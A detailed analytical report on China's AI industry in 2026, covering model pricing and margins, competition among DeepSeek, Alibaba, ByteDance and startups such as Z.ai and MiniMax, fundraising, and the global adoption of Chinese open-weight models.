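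A smaller model can also make up for its size by reasoning for longer. DeepSeek found that V4-Flash could match V4-Pro on reasoning tasks if it used more tokens, though it remained behind on the hardest agent tasks. V4-Flash uses about a quarter as many parameters per token as V4-Pro, so generating four times as many tokens would cancel most of the saving.

Chinese models are not always cheap. Running Kimi K3 through the tests in the Artificial Analysis index cost $2,437, and *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* concludes that Moonshot did not price it as a discount substitute for American models. It can still be good value on particular tasks. Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review* puts its cost at $2.03 per task on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, which is about half the cost of GPT-5.6 Sol. Neurohive does not explain how it arrived at the $2.03 figure.

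### Lower costs or lower margins?

A developer can charge less because its model costs less to run or because it accepts a smaller profit. Gordon writes that Chinese companies sacrifice profit margins to win market share, but gives no figures. The available estimates suggest that their gross margins, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of their services, are positive. DeepSeek's was 44.6 percent from January to July 2026, according to internal data reported by The Information and cited in 聯合新聞網's *陸算力助攻AI獲利爆發 德銀估推理API毛利率高達80%*. Z.ai and MiniMax earned about 30 percent on running their models. These companies can still lose money overall, because gross margins leave out most research and training.

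Deutsche Bank estimates a much higher gross margin, about 80 percent, for V4.1 Flash on Huawei chips. The bank treats this as an optimistic case, partly because DeepSeek may pay less for the chips than its competitors do. The estimate also relies on DeepSeek's two hours of data. *DeepSeek揭秘！昇腾每卡每小时挣118元* (赵, 2026) reports that DeepSeek used these data to calculate revenue of 118 yuan ($17.60) per chip per hour, assuming the chips were 80 percent busy.

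Margins alone probably cannot explain the largest price differences. DeepSeek spends an average of 55 cents on direct costs for every dollar of revenue. A company with the same costs and an 80 percent margin would charge 2.8 times as much. In July 2026, however, Claude Fable 5 cost $50 per million output tokens, 57 times DeepSeek V4 Pro's price of $0.87. Fable was also the more capable model, so the rest of the difference reflects some mixture of higher running costs and customers' willingness to pay for better results.

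Cheap electricity explains little of the low cost. If a chip and its cooling used 2 kilowatts at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the power would cost 20 cents an hour, about 1 percent of the revenue DeepSeek reported. Cheaper hardware could matter more. George Chen of the Asia Group, a consultancy, told Gordon that a Chinese company could buy ten local chips for the price of one Nvidia chip, although each local chip does less work.

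Changes in price are also a poor guide to changes in cost. Gordon reports a July price of $0.87 for V4 Pro's output, exactly a quarter of the $3.48 that CAISI listed in May. DeepSeek is unlikely to have cut the cost of running the same model by three quarters in under three months, so the price cut was probably at least partly a business decision. At the July output price, the job with 90 percent cached input would cost 23 cents instead of 36, even with input prices unchanged.

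Open weights make it possible to separate the cost of running a model from the developer's margin. An independent company that runs V4 Pro or Kimi K3 has no training costs to recover and less reason than the developer to sell at a loss to promote the model. If several such companies can profitably match the developer's price on rented chips, the model is cheap to run. If they all have to charge much more, the developer is probably accepting a lower margin or paying less for its hardware. SemiAnalysis has measured how many tokens Kimi K3 processes per dollar on different chips, but the comparison also requires the independent companies' accounts, including how busy their chips are and how much of their input is cached.

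## How do Chinese developers compete for users, revenue and capital?

Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent offer free chatbots and pay for them with money from shopping, advertising and games. Most startups can't match that, so they sell API access and coding tools, often to customers abroad. These startups' revenue grew several-fold in 2026, and some raised their prices because demand exceeded the computing power available. Even so, Z.ai and MiniMax each spent more than twice their revenue on research and development in the first half of the year, and both depend on investors to cover their losses.

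### The price war of May 2024

DeepSeek started the price war in early May 2024 by releasing DeepSeek-V2 at 1 yuan (about 14 US cents) per million input tokens. That was roughly one-seventh of the cost of Meta's Llama 3 70B and one-seventieth of GPT-4 Turbo's, according to cnyes' *AI界最強鯰魚！DeepSeek兩年衝出兆元身價 市場為何又開始懷疑？* (2025). Competitors responded within about two weeks.

| Date in May 2024 | Company | Price per million input tokens |
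|---|---|---|
| 6 | DeepSeek | 1 yuan for DeepSeek-V2 |
| 11 | Z.ai | GLM-3 Turbo cut from 5 yuan to 1 yuan |
| 15 | ByteDance | 0.8 yuan for its main Doubao model |
| 21 | Alibaba | Qwen-Long cut from 20 yuan to 0.5 yuan |
| 21 | Baidu | Two smaller Ernie models made free |
| 22 | Tencent | Its smallest model made free |

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said his rule was to charge slightly more than cost. Competitors whose models cost more to run may have sold at a loss. The internet companies could easily afford to, because they had little revenue from selling models to lose. Even a year later, in the first half of 2025, the whole Chinese market for models sold as an online service was worth only 1.29 billion yuan, according to Caixin Global.

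### Prices in 2025 and 2026

Prices have since gone up as well as down. DeepSeek ended an introductory discount on V3 in February 2025, then cut its API prices by more than half in September with V3.2-Exp. In the first quarter of 2026, Z.ai raised its API prices by 83 percent, and API use still grew by 400 percent, according to Exame's *Na guerra da IA chinesa, Z.AI paga o preço* (2026). By April, Alibaba and Baidu were raising prices too, according to Gordon's *Blazing hot IPOs, an AI agent craze* (2026).

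DeepSeek made a temporary 75 percent discount on V4 Pro permanent, according to The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time* (2026). In mid-August, however, the company significantly raised the prices of its newest flagship models. Its growth in October came from V4.1 Flash, a smaller model released in September. Tian Feng, an analyst quoted in Global Times' *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions*, considers that growth especially impressive after the price increase, but it is weak evidence that customers accepted the higher flagship prices.

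By late 2026 the market had two price levels. Moonshot AI charges about as much for Kimi K3 as Anthropic does for its mid-range Sonnet models, according to Hindustan Times' *Moonshot AI plans Hong Kong IPO* (2026). Prices for simpler, high-volume work are still very low. DeepSeek charges 1 yuan per million tokens of new input for V4.1 Flash, the same as it charged for the far less capable V2 in 2024. Z.ai sells GLM-5.3-Flash for a tenth of the price of GLM-5.2.

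The shortage of computing power probably explains much of the increase at the upper level. Moonshot stopped accepting new consumer subscriptions on July 19, within days of releasing Kimi K3, because it could not serve everyone who wanted to use it. On November 16 DeepSeek limited the length of free users' conversations and their daily use to save capacity for paying API customers, OhmyNews reports. A company that cannot serve more customers has little reason to cut prices to attract them.

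### The contest for chatbot users

More than 700 million people in China used generative AI in June 2026, up from 602 million six months earlier, according to The Straits Times' *Users of generative AI in China surges by over 100 million* (2026). Two research companies, QuestMobile and Xsignal, estimate how many people use each app. QuestMobile's figures in the table come from iFeng's *QuestMobile发布AI原生APP用户规模榜* (2026), and Xsignal's come from Du and Luo (2026), in *AI App月报*.

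| App | Owner | Monthly users, first half of 2026 (QuestMobile) | Monthly users, July 2026 (Xsignal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao | ByteDance | 382 million | 529 million |
| Qwen | Alibaba | 167 million | 177 million |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek | 130 million | 139 million |
| Yuanbao | Tencent | Below 130 million | Below 139 million |
| Kimi | Moonshot AI | Below 130 million | 42 million |

Yuanbao and Kimi ranked below DeepSeek in both rankings, so DeepSeek's user counts are their upper limits. Xsignal also counts 192 million users for Quark, another Alibaba app, but many of them may also use Qwen. The two companies' counts for Doubao differ by 147 million, probably because they use different methods, but both put Doubao, Qwen and DeepSeek in the same order.

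By September Doubao had 419 million users, according to QuestMobile figures in ITHome's *报告称红果免费短剧用户量超越豆包* (2026). That is about three quarters of the 546 million people who used any AI app that month. The average Doubao user opened the app 72 times that month and spent 132.5 minutes in it, or less than two minutes per visit. DeepSeek has far fewer users, but they spend slightly longer in its app, averaging 136.7 minutes a month.

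The internet companies spent heavily to attract users around Lunar New Year in February 2026. Alibaba set aside 3 billion yuan for Qwen, Tencent 1 billion for Yuanbao and Baidu 500 million for its assistant. Following the holiday custom of giving cash in red envelopes, they let users win money by opening an app or inviting friends. Alibaba also paid for drinks that people ordered through Qwen, which got them used to shopping with a chatbot. The three budgets totaled 4.5 billion yuan, nearly five times Z.ai's revenue for the first half of the year.

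Doubao had 100 million daily users over the holiday, according to Gordon. Developers also timed their releases for the season. *Billions in cash, trillions in tokens* (Li, 2026) describes the season as the most concentrated period of model launches in China up to then.

It is less clear that the giveaways had a lasting effect. According to Du and Luo, the number of AI apps with more than 10 million monthly users stayed at 12 or 13 after the promotions ended. Qwen's monthly users fell 15 percent in July. Kimi's rose 62 percent that month after Moonshot released K3, so a much-discussed model can attract users without a large promotion.

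### Why can internet companies subsidize a chatbot?

Each answer a chatbot gives uses computing power, so free users cost money. Suppose a chatbot costs 1 yuan per user per month to run, and one user in 100 pays 30 yuan a month for a subscription. The developer then receives an average of 0.30 yuan per user each month and loses 0.70 yuan. With 100 million users, it would lose 70 million yuan a month.

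A company with a shopping site can recover that loss through sales commissions. At a 3 percent commission, it breaks even when the chatbot leads the average user to buy an extra 23 yuan of goods a month. In October 2025, ByteDance connected Doubao to the shopping service of Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, and Doubao can now show products for sale. Alibaba's map app, Amap, uses Qwen to recommend places nearby.

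These companies can also promote a chatbot inside apps that most of the country already uses. WeChat has 1.15 billion monthly users, Douyin 1.03 billion, Taobao 983 million and the payment app Alipay 952 million, according to QuestMobile. Startups often have to buy advertising from these companies.

The internet companies also have existing businesses to protect. Caixin Global describes them as competing for digital "gateways", the places where people start when they want to search, shop or get directions. If people began asking Doubao what to buy, ByteDance would decide which shops they saw first, and Alibaba could lose sales on Taobao. Alibaba may therefore find Qwen worth funding even if the chatbot never makes a profit.

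Owning a popular app does not guarantee that a company's chatbot will attract many users. Tencent owns WeChat, the most widely used app in China, but its chatbot, Yuanbao, has fewer users than DeepSeek's, even though DeepSeek has no shopping or messaging service.

### What do the startups sell?

Coding has become Z.ai's most important market. A coding agent uses far more tokens than a person chatting, and customers can soon tell whether the code works. Z.ai sells coding subscriptions and API access. Its platform had 7.4 million users by late August, and average daily use by its ten largest customers was 98 times its January level, according to Z.ai's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026).

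This has changed Z.ai's main source of revenue within a year. In the first half of 2025, the company earned 85 percent of its revenue from installing models on customers' own computers, a service that appeals to banks and public bodies with sensitive data. In the first half of 2026, it earned 86.5 percent from its API and related online services. Revenue from installations fell by a fifth, to 129 million yuan.

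MiniMax depends more on foreign customers, earning 61 percent of its revenue outside mainland China in the first half of 2026, according to its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026). Sales to businesses and developers rose eightfold to $73.9 million and overtook sales of its consumer products, which doubled to $42.6 million. MiniMax also cut its sales and distribution costs by 18 percent, so this growth did not come from more advertising.

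The domestic market still matters to MiniMax, since its revenue grew more than fivefold in mainland China and just over threefold abroad.

### What do the accounts of Z.ai and MiniMax show?

Z.ai and MiniMax publish accounts because their shares trade in Hong Kong. The table converts Z.ai's figures at about 6.72 yuan to the dollar, the rate implied by the company's own conversions.

| First half of 2026 | Z.ai | MiniMax |
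|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $142 million | $117 million |
| Growth in revenue from a year earlier | 400% | 283% |
| Gross profit | $37 million | $21 million |
| Gross margin | 26.4% | 17.9% |
| Research and development | $317 million | $297 million |
| Net loss | $308 million | $358 million |
| Adjusted net loss | $292 million | $293 million |

MiniMax's adjusted loss more than doubled from a year earlier and Z.ai's rose by 12 percent, although both companies reported smaller net losses. The net figures are misleading. MiniMax's net loss in the first half of 2025 included a $254 million charge, mostly because convertible shares held by its early investors had become more valuable. Accounting rules treated those shares as debt, so the increase in their value counted as a loss even though no cash left the company. The adjusted figures exclude such items.

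Z.ai's adjusted loss did shrink relative to sales, from 9.2 yuan to 2.1 yuan for every yuan of revenue, according to Huxiu's *营收涨4倍、亏损20亿，智谱还没证明自己* (2026). Huxiu also notes that Z.ai's gross profit rose by about 160 million yuan while its research spending rose by about 540 million, so the extra profit covered less than a third of the extra spending.

#### Computing costs

Training accounts for much of the research spending. MiniMax attributes the increase in its research costs, from $124 million to $297 million, mainly to cloud computing for training. Its 568 employees cost $69 million in total, so at least $228 million of the research spending went to something other than pay, and most of that was probably computing.

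Z.ai reports that its API revenue per yuan spent on computing, including training, rose about 14-fold in a year. API revenue itself rose about 28-fold, so computing costs must have roughly doubled.

Some of Z.ai's other claims are hard to reconcile with its accounts. The company says its average API price rose by about 101 percent between the start of the year and late August, and its cost of running models fell by 80 percent per token. Its API margin was about 19 percent in 2025, so those two changes would have raised it to about 92 percent, but the margin in the first half of 2026 was 24.6 percent. Much of the saving may have come after June or applied only to some models and chips. Customers may also have switched to more expensive models, which would raise both the average price and the average cost.

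#### Revenue since June

Both companies grew quickly over the summer. Z.ai's annualised revenue was $1.6 billion in August, up from $1 billion in early July. MiniMax's was $800 million in August, according to Caixin's *MiniMax上半年收入1.17亿美元超2025全年 8月ARR达8亿美元* (2026). These figures are a poor guide to full-year revenue, because Z.ai multiplied one month's revenue by 12 and customers who pay by the token can leave at any time.

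At August's pace, Z.ai would bring in about 5.4 billion yuan of revenue in six months. If its API margin stayed the same, its gross profit would cover 62 percent of what it spent on research in the first half. To cover all of that spending, it would need a margin of about 40 percent, slightly less than the 44.6 percent reported for DeepSeek. At MiniMax's August pace and first-half margin, gross profit would cover only 24 percent of its research spending.

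Moonshot AI was earning about $1 billion a year in October. The latest figures for the three companies total $3.4 billion. Anthropic's equivalent figure at the end of July was $65 billion, 19 times as much, according to The Standard's *China's Zhipu AI revenue quintuples in first half, loss narrows* (2026).

### Where does the capital come from?

DeepSeek took no outside investment until June 2026, when it raised more than 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion) at a valuation above $50 billion. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, supplied about 20 billion yuan of that. The other investors, including Tencent and the battery maker CATL, received no voting rights and cannot sell their stakes for five years. The only exception was the state's AI investment fund, which received voting rights.

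DeepSeek raised roughly 100 billion yuan in October, about twice as much as in its earlier round, with Tencent and CATL again among the largest investors. It originally sought 50 billion yuan, according to The Standard's *DeepSeek wrapping up $15 billion fundraising to fuel AI race* (2026). OhmyNews reports that the largest share of the money raised this year will go to the company's own data centers, which will use about a gigawatt of power. The two rounds total about $22 billion. Anthropic and OpenAI have each raised more than $100 billion, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek raises US$15 billion in challenge to leading US labs*.

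Moonshot AI's valuation rose more than elevenfold in about a year. It went from $4.3 billion in late 2025 to $20 billion in May 2026, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI targets a $30 billion valuation* (2026). It then reached $31.5 billion in the summer and about $50 billion by October, according to The Straits Times' *Moonshot said to eye Hong Kong IPO in early 2027* (2026). The October valuation was about 50 times Moonshot's annualized revenue. The company plans to list in Hong Kong in the first quarter of 2027 and may raise up to $5 billion.

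Z.ai and MiniMax raised fairly little when they listed in January 2026. Z.ai raised HK$4.17 billion (about $530 million) and MiniMax raised HK$4.82 billion (about $620 million). They raised much more after their share prices had risen sharply. Exame reports that Z.ai issued $4 billion of new shares in July, and in September the company announced plans to raise another $5 billion from shares and convertible bonds, according to Bamboo Works' *Z.AI* (2026). MiniMax raised HK$16.04 billion (about $2.1 billion) in July, according to The Standard's *China's MiniMax sees revenue nearly quadruple in first half*.

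Share prices have been volatile. Z.ai's shares, sold at HK$116.20 in January, peaked at HK$2,980 in June and closed at HK$1,195 on August 31. Shortly before MiniMax's August results, its shares were trading almost 80 percent below their March peak, according to wallstreet-online's *MiniMax vervierfacht Umsatz* (2026).

### Does the United States invest 23 times as much?

Stanford HAI's 2026 AI Index puts private AI investment in 2025 at $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China. This 23-to-1 ratio is a poor measure of how much the two countries spend on AI.

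The figures for private investment leave out what large companies spend from their own income. Alibaba's capital spending in 2025 was $17 billion and Tencent's was $11.6 billion, according to Gordon, together more than twice the index's total for China. Among American companies, Alphabet spent $94 billion and Meta spent $75 billion. Adding these four companies' capital spending to the national totals gives $455 billion for the United States and $41 billion for China, or about 11 to 1.

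This correction is rough because not all capital spending is for AI, the American total still omits Amazon and Microsoft, and the Chinese total omits ByteDance. Adding the two kinds of spending also counts some money twice, because AI startups use much of what they raise to rent computers from the same large companies.

The index also misses some state money. According to The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026), the index acknowledges that its figure "likely understates" Chinese spending because government investment funds often do not appear in databases of private deals. DeepSeek, which still relied on its founder's money in 2025, would have added little or nothing to the total.

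Chinese investment has also grown since then. AI companies in Beijing raised more than 95 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, over 30 percent of the national total, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing's AI Sector Attracts Over 95 Billion Yuan in Financing* (2026). That implies AI companies across China raised roughly 317 billion yuan ($47 billion) in those six months, almost four times the index's figure for all of 2025. However, the city may use a broader definition that includes loans, share listings or state funds.

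Capital spending is rising as well. According to Du and Luo, Alibaba and Tencent spent a combined 120 billion yuan (about $18 billion) in the second quarter of 2026, 60 percent of their total for all of 2025. The United States almost certainly still invests several times as much as China, but the ratio is probably lower than 23 to 1.

### Can the competition last?

More startups seem likely to drop out. Z.ai's first-half revenue was about 30 percent below analysts' forecasts, and it lacks the resources to compete with Tencent, ByteDance and Alibaba, according to Bloomberg analysis reported in Lianhe Zaobao's *中国AI企业智谱上半年营收逊于预期* (2026). MiniMax missed its forecasts by about 19 percent.

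DeepSeek also puts pressure on the other startups. Some commentators speak of a "DeepSeek death zone", meaning that a developer will struggle to survive if its model is neither better nor cheaper than DeepSeek's. When DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September, shares in Z.ai and MiniMax fell.

However, the startups have enough money for now. MiniMax had $1.3 billion at the end of June and raised $2.1 billion in July. Together, these sums would cover its adjusted losses for almost six years at the rate of the first half of 2026, or for a little over two years if the losses keep doubling annually. Z.ai's revenue is growing much faster than its costs, and analysts at J.P. Morgan expect it to make an adjusted profit by 2028. Customers have also kept buying while some prices rose, which did not happen in the price war of 2024.

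The startups' prospects depend heavily on how long computing power stays scarce. Z.ai says the shortage limits its growth and affects its service at busy times, according to Ekonomim's *Çinli yapay zekâ şirketi Z.ai’nin geliri yüzde 400 arttı*. But the shortage also protects the startups, because competitors with no spare capacity gain little from undercutting them. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent are now spending heavily on data centers. Once those open, another price war is likely, and a startup without a clearly better model or loyal customers would probably have to merge, specialize or stop training its own models. The internet companies could keep going much longer because they do not rely on their models for income.

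## Why do Chinese developers release open weights, and who uses them?

Chinese developers publish model weights mainly for commercial reasons. A free model can bring them a reputation, foreign users and sales of related services, though they give up some direct revenue. DeepSeek's success with R1 in January 2025 pushed several competitors to open their own models. By early 2026 Chinese open models had far more downloads than American ones, and developers around the world were basing most of their new modified models on them. European models had the largest share of these adaptations in January 2024 but have since lost almost all of it.

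### What does a developer gain by giving a model away?

Meinhardt and colleagues point out that a little-known laboratory can earn credibility quickly by letting other researchers test its model. In February 2026, DeepSeek had the most followers of any organization on Hugging Face, the main website for publishing and downloading open models, and Alibaba's Qwen team ranked fourth, according to Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* (2026). This visibility probably helps with hiring too, since researchers can show outsiders what they have built.

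Releasing free models can also help Alibaba sell cloud computing. A company that downloads Qwen still needs chips to run it, and Alibaba is China's largest cloud provider. It advertises HP and AstraZeneca as customers. Singapore's national AI program chose Qwen3 as the base for its main language model, and Meinhardt and colleagues think this choice could bring Alibaba's cloud business more customers from Southeast Asia.

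Open weights also make a Chinese model easier to trust abroad. A foreign company may not want to send its data to servers in China, but it can run an open model on its own computers or pay a local host. Airbnb, which uses Qwen for customer service, told Gordon that its Chinese models were all open and ran through approved providers based in the United States. Nobody can withdraw a model once a customer has downloaded it. In June 2026, US officials briefly cut off some foreign users from Anthropic's strongest models. Days later, Z.ai announced GLM-5.2. The company has been seeking business from governments that want to run AI on their own hardware.

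The drawback of releasing open weights is that anyone else can sell access to the same model. More than 40 companies offer DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash-1017, an updated V4.1 Flash, on the marketplace OpenRouter, according to DonanımHaber's *Yapay zekâ pazarında Çin rüzgarı sürüyor*. Competition among them, along with heavy caching, has lowered the average price to about $0.0094 per million input tokens and $0.65 per million output tokens. The model processed 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter in the last full week of November. If 2 percent of those were output, customers paid about $2.2 million, which DeepSeek had to share with the other hosts. By comparison, Anthropic's annualized revenue at the end of July works out to about $1.25 billion a week.

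Open models in general show the same pattern. Mozilla reported in July 2026 that they accounted for roughly a third of AI use but only 4 percent of revenue.

### How did DeepSeek-R1 change other companies' choices?

Several Chinese developers published weights before R1, but often with restrictions. Alibaba limited the use of some Qwen2.5 models, and DeepSeek limited large-scale commercial use of V3. R1 and Qwen3 came with standard licenses that allow almost any use. Moonshot AI's license for Kimi K2 is nearly as permissive, but commercial products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue must credit the model.

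R1 made it harder to sell a closed model of similar quality, because customers could get R1 for free. Even Baidu, whose chief executive had been one of China's strongest defenders of closed models, released the weights of its Ernie 4.5 models in June 2025. Baidu also makes AI chips and a programming framework called PaddlePaddle, and Hugging Face suggests that open models can attract developers to both.

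Moonshot AI, Z.ai and MiniMax responded to DeepSeek's R1 within months, with Kimi K2, GLM-4.5 and MiniMax M2. Moonshot was losing chatbot users at the time, and an open model let it reach programmers who would never have installed its app. Tencent first built R1 into its consumer products, then from May 2025 released more open models of its own, mostly for images, video and 3D objects. R1 also made it practical for companies such as Xiaomi and Meituan to train models for their own businesses, because they could learn from a strong public reasoning model.

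ByteDance has opened less than the others. It has released a coding model, a model that operates software by looking at the screen, and a set of test questions, but it competes mainly through its apps. Because Doubao is already so popular, ByteDance also has less to gain from openness.

### Which strong models have stayed closed?

When Alibaba launched its flagship model, the 2.4-trillion-parameter Qwen3.8-Max, on August 3, 2026, it promised to publish the weights the following week (Zhang, 2026, *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models*). In mid-November it released its next flagship, Qwen4-Max, without the weights. *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* (Ding and Anderson) connects this decision with official concern about cyberattacks. Tencent and Moonshot AI reduced their latest models' ability to assist such attacks. Alibaba may also have had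 a commercial reason, because it was selling access to Qwen4-Max by subscription.

New export rules could make closed releases more attractive. On October 16, China's Commerce Ministry proposed restrictions that could cover the weights of models with at least 2 trillion parameters, such as Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max, according to *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (The Straits Times, 2026). The draft offers simpler procedures for open-source technology, such as automatic licensing. The restrictions would not cover API access, according to *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026). A developer could therefore sell access to a very large model abroad without a license but might need one to publish its weights.

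Some models are late for a different reason. Z.ai has reportedly postponed GLM releases because it lacks advanced chips, according to Tom's Hardware.

### The ATOM study: downloads and derivatives

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) has the most detailed figures on the use of open models. It tracks about 1,500 language models released since ChatGPT. Hugging Face supplied monthly download figures for the main developers up to July 2025, after which Lambert and Brand collected daily totals themselves. They assigned each model to China, the United States or Europe based on where the organization that released it is headquartered.

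| Region | Cumulative downloads, March 2025 | Cumulative downloads, March 2026 | Growth | Share, March 2025 | Share, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 97 million | 1.15 billion | 11.9-fold | 29% | 56% |
| United States | 177 million | 723 million | 4.1-fold | 52% | 36% |
| Europe | 65 million | 163 million | 2.5-fold | 19% | 8% |

Downloads of Chinese models overtook those of American models in the summer of 2025. Downloads of European models also grew over the year, but much more slowly than either, so Europe's share fell by more than half.

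Lambert and Brand also counted new derivatives, models that people make by training or adapting an existing one. Derivatives take more effort than downloads, so they are better evidence that developers are building on a model. Their count excludes derivatives with five or fewer downloads and copies merely repackaged to run on a personal computer.

Europe's share of new derivatives fell from 58 percent in January 2024 to 4 percent in February 2026. The early peak came almost entirely from two models by France's Mistral AI, Mistral 7B and Mixtral. Europe lost share first to the United States, after Meta released Llama 3 in April 2024, and then to China. China's share rose from 10 percent in November 2023 to 70 percent in February 2026. Qwen accounted for 69 of those 70 percentage points, so developers were building very few derivatives on DeepSeek, Kimi or GLM.

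### What do the download figures measure?

Hugging Face's download figures don't measure how many people use a model. They count any request for a model's files, including those from software that fetches the same model every time it runs a test. But a cloud company may download a model once and serve it to thousands of customers. The figures also omit downloads from other sites, such as Alibaba's ModelScope.

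Small models, those with fewer than 10 billion parameters, account for about three quarters of the downloads because they are cheap to run and suit automated tests. In February 2026, six small Qwen3 models had 32.9 million downloads, about as many as all the models from Z.ai, MiniMax, Mistral, Moonshot AI, Nvidia and OpenAI combined. By late May, a Qwen model with 2 billion parameters had 207 million downloads, eight times as many as DeepSeek-R1. China's lead in downloads is therefore weak evidence of who makes the most capable open models.

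Lambert and Brand correct for size by comparing each model with others in its size class at the same number of days after release. A score of 1 means a model has as many downloads as the tenth-ranked model in its class had at that point. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B scored 20 after six months, while DeepSeek V3.2 stayed below 1 throughout. Some large Chinese models spread quickly, and Z.ai's GLM-5 also reached 20 after a month, but the American position is stronger than total downloads suggest.

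The European figures need the most caution, because the group includes only Mistral and Hugging Face, which publishes small models of its own. Classifying Hugging Face as European is also debatable, because its head office is in New York. The study includes no British developer and counts Google DeepMind's Gemma models as American. Mistral still does well among models with 100 to 250 billion parameters, where its models, mostly from 2024, held second to fifth place in late May.

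The decline would probably be large even with a broader European group. Mistral made up nearly all of Europe's share at its peak, so the fall is mostly due to developers switching from Mistral's models to others.

Company and government totals are much higher than the study's. Alibaba claimed 3 billion Qwen downloads in August 2026, compared with 942 million in the ATOM data for March. At February's rate of 154 million a month, Qwen would have added about 770 million over the next five months, which is less than half of the difference. Alibaba may have included downloads from other websites and of other types of model.

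### Who builds on Chinese models abroad?

South Korean developers have quickly adopted Chinese base models. Of 1,845 models they published on Hugging Face between January and August 2026, 49.3 percent had a Chinese base model, 35.9 percent an American one and 14.9 percent a South Korean one. The Chinese share was 22 percent in 2025 and 1.2 percent in 2023. These figures come from a South Korean think tank, as reported in Global Times' *Chinese AI models underpin nearly half of S.Korean developers' new releases* (2026). The think tank named low cost and the wide choice of models as the main attractions.

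Some American companies use Chinese models for routine work. DoorDash delegates simpler coding tasks to Kimi, and the cryptocurrency company Coinbase says it halved its AI spending partly by moving employees to Kimi and GLM. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, built its Composer 2 model on Kimi. Customers using Composer 2 may not know that a Chinese company, Moonshot AI, trained the underlying model, and they would not appear in Moonshot's user numbers.

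### Which models do scientists use?

Scientific papers are a check on the download figures, because researchers say which models they used. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026) searched the full text of 21 million papers for the names of language models. Software then removed papers that only mentioned a model or used one only to help with the writing. This left 157,446 papers, published between January 2023 and June 2026, that used a model in their research.

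About 40 percent of the papers used a single family of models. They reveal more about researchers' preferences than papers that compare many models, whose authors may include a model just for completeness. OpenAI's GPT models appeared in 80.9 percent of these single-family papers in 2023 and 44.2 percent in the first half of 2026. Open-weight families together reached 44.0 percent, half of it from Qwen:

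- **Qwen:** 22.0 percent
- **Llama:** 8.6 percent
- **DeepSeek:** 3.0 percent
- **Mistral:** 0.8 percent

Europe has lost ground among researchers too. Among papers that used several model families, the French developer Mistral's share fell from 20.6 percent in 2024 to 12.1 percent in 2026.

Much of the growth came from researchers in China. After adjusting for date and research field, Dunivin estimated that a 2026 paper from a Chinese institution that used only one model family had a 37.1 percent chance of using a Chinese open model. For papers with no apparent link to China, the chance was 9.2 percent, up from 0.3 percent in 2023. Papers from Chinese institutions were slightly less likely than papers with no apparent link to China to use open models from other countries. Researchers in China therefore seem to prefer Chinese models in particular rather than open models in general, whether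 for language, price or convenience.

The comparison between countries is less reliable than the overall shares because Dunivin could identify an author's country for only 39.5 percent of the 2026 papers that used Qwen. Publication also takes months, so models released in the spring of 2026 hardly appear.

### OpenRouter: a large lead in one marketplace

OpenRouter lets programmers send requests to many companies' models through one account. In December 2025 it served more than 5 million developers and offered over 300 models, according to *State of AI* (Aubakirova and Midha, 2025). Chinese open models' share of its tokens rose from 1.2 percent in late 2024 to nearly 30 percent at times in 2025. By July 2026 the five most-used models were all Chinese and open-weight, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026).

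The table shows the week of November 23–29, 2026. The first two rows and the total come from etnet's *【ＡＩ】中國AI大模型周調用量環比增近50%，DeepSeek單款模型達100萬億Token創新高* (2026).

| Models | Tokens | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese models in the top nine | 165.94 trillion | 65.8% |
| American models in the top nine | 13.94 trillion | 5.5% |
| All models outside the top nine | 72.12 trillion | 28.6% |
| Total | 252 trillion | 100% |

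etnet reports that use of Chinese models was 11.9 times that of American ones, but this ratio covers only the top nine. If every other model were American, the Chinese lead would be 1.9 to 1. The real ratio must be higher than that, but the published figures do not show how much higher. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash-1017 also accounts for 40 percent of the marketplace by itself, so one company's decisions about prices or new models could change the national shares within weeks.

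Lambert and Brand give a Chinese share of 72.7 percent for January 2026. That figure covers only the ten most-used open models, so it can't be compared with the 65.8 percent in the table.

Data from the OpenRouter marketplace exclude developers' own APIs, other cloud platforms, chatbot apps and models that companies run on their own computers, as Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) points out. OpenRouter's 252 trillion tokens in a week are about half of what people in China used in a single day in June. Some news reports still treat OpenRouter as the whole market, as ARY News did in the headline *Chinese open-source AI models capture nearly 30% of global usage* (2025).

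OpenRouter's data probably overstate the use of cheap open models. The service appeals to programmers who want to compare prices and switch between models, while a bank with an Anthropic contract has little reason to use it. The data also measure use in tokens, so a coding agent that rereads the same files thousands of times counts for far more than a short legal question, even if the customer would pay more for the legal answer. Yicai Global notes that models from outside China remain highly competitive for valuable tasks.

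### National strategy or necessity?

Some analysts see open release as a national strategy. According to UC Today, Mozilla describes it as deliberate industrial policy and cites a government directive that promotes open models. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress, argues that China is seeking leadership through wide adoption instead of a single breakthrough model. The paper does not settle whether China chose this approach or adapted to its circumstances.

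The timing suggests that the government did not start the trend toward open weights. Official plans have supported open-source AI since 2017, yet Baidu defended closed models until 2025. It changed course after the success of DeepSeek, a private company that, according to Meinhardt and colleagues, had received little or no direct state support. China's premier invited DeepSeek's founder to a high-level meeting only after V3 had attracted attention. Chinese companies also still make different choices about whether to release weights, as ByteDance's apps and Alibaba's Qwen4-Max show.

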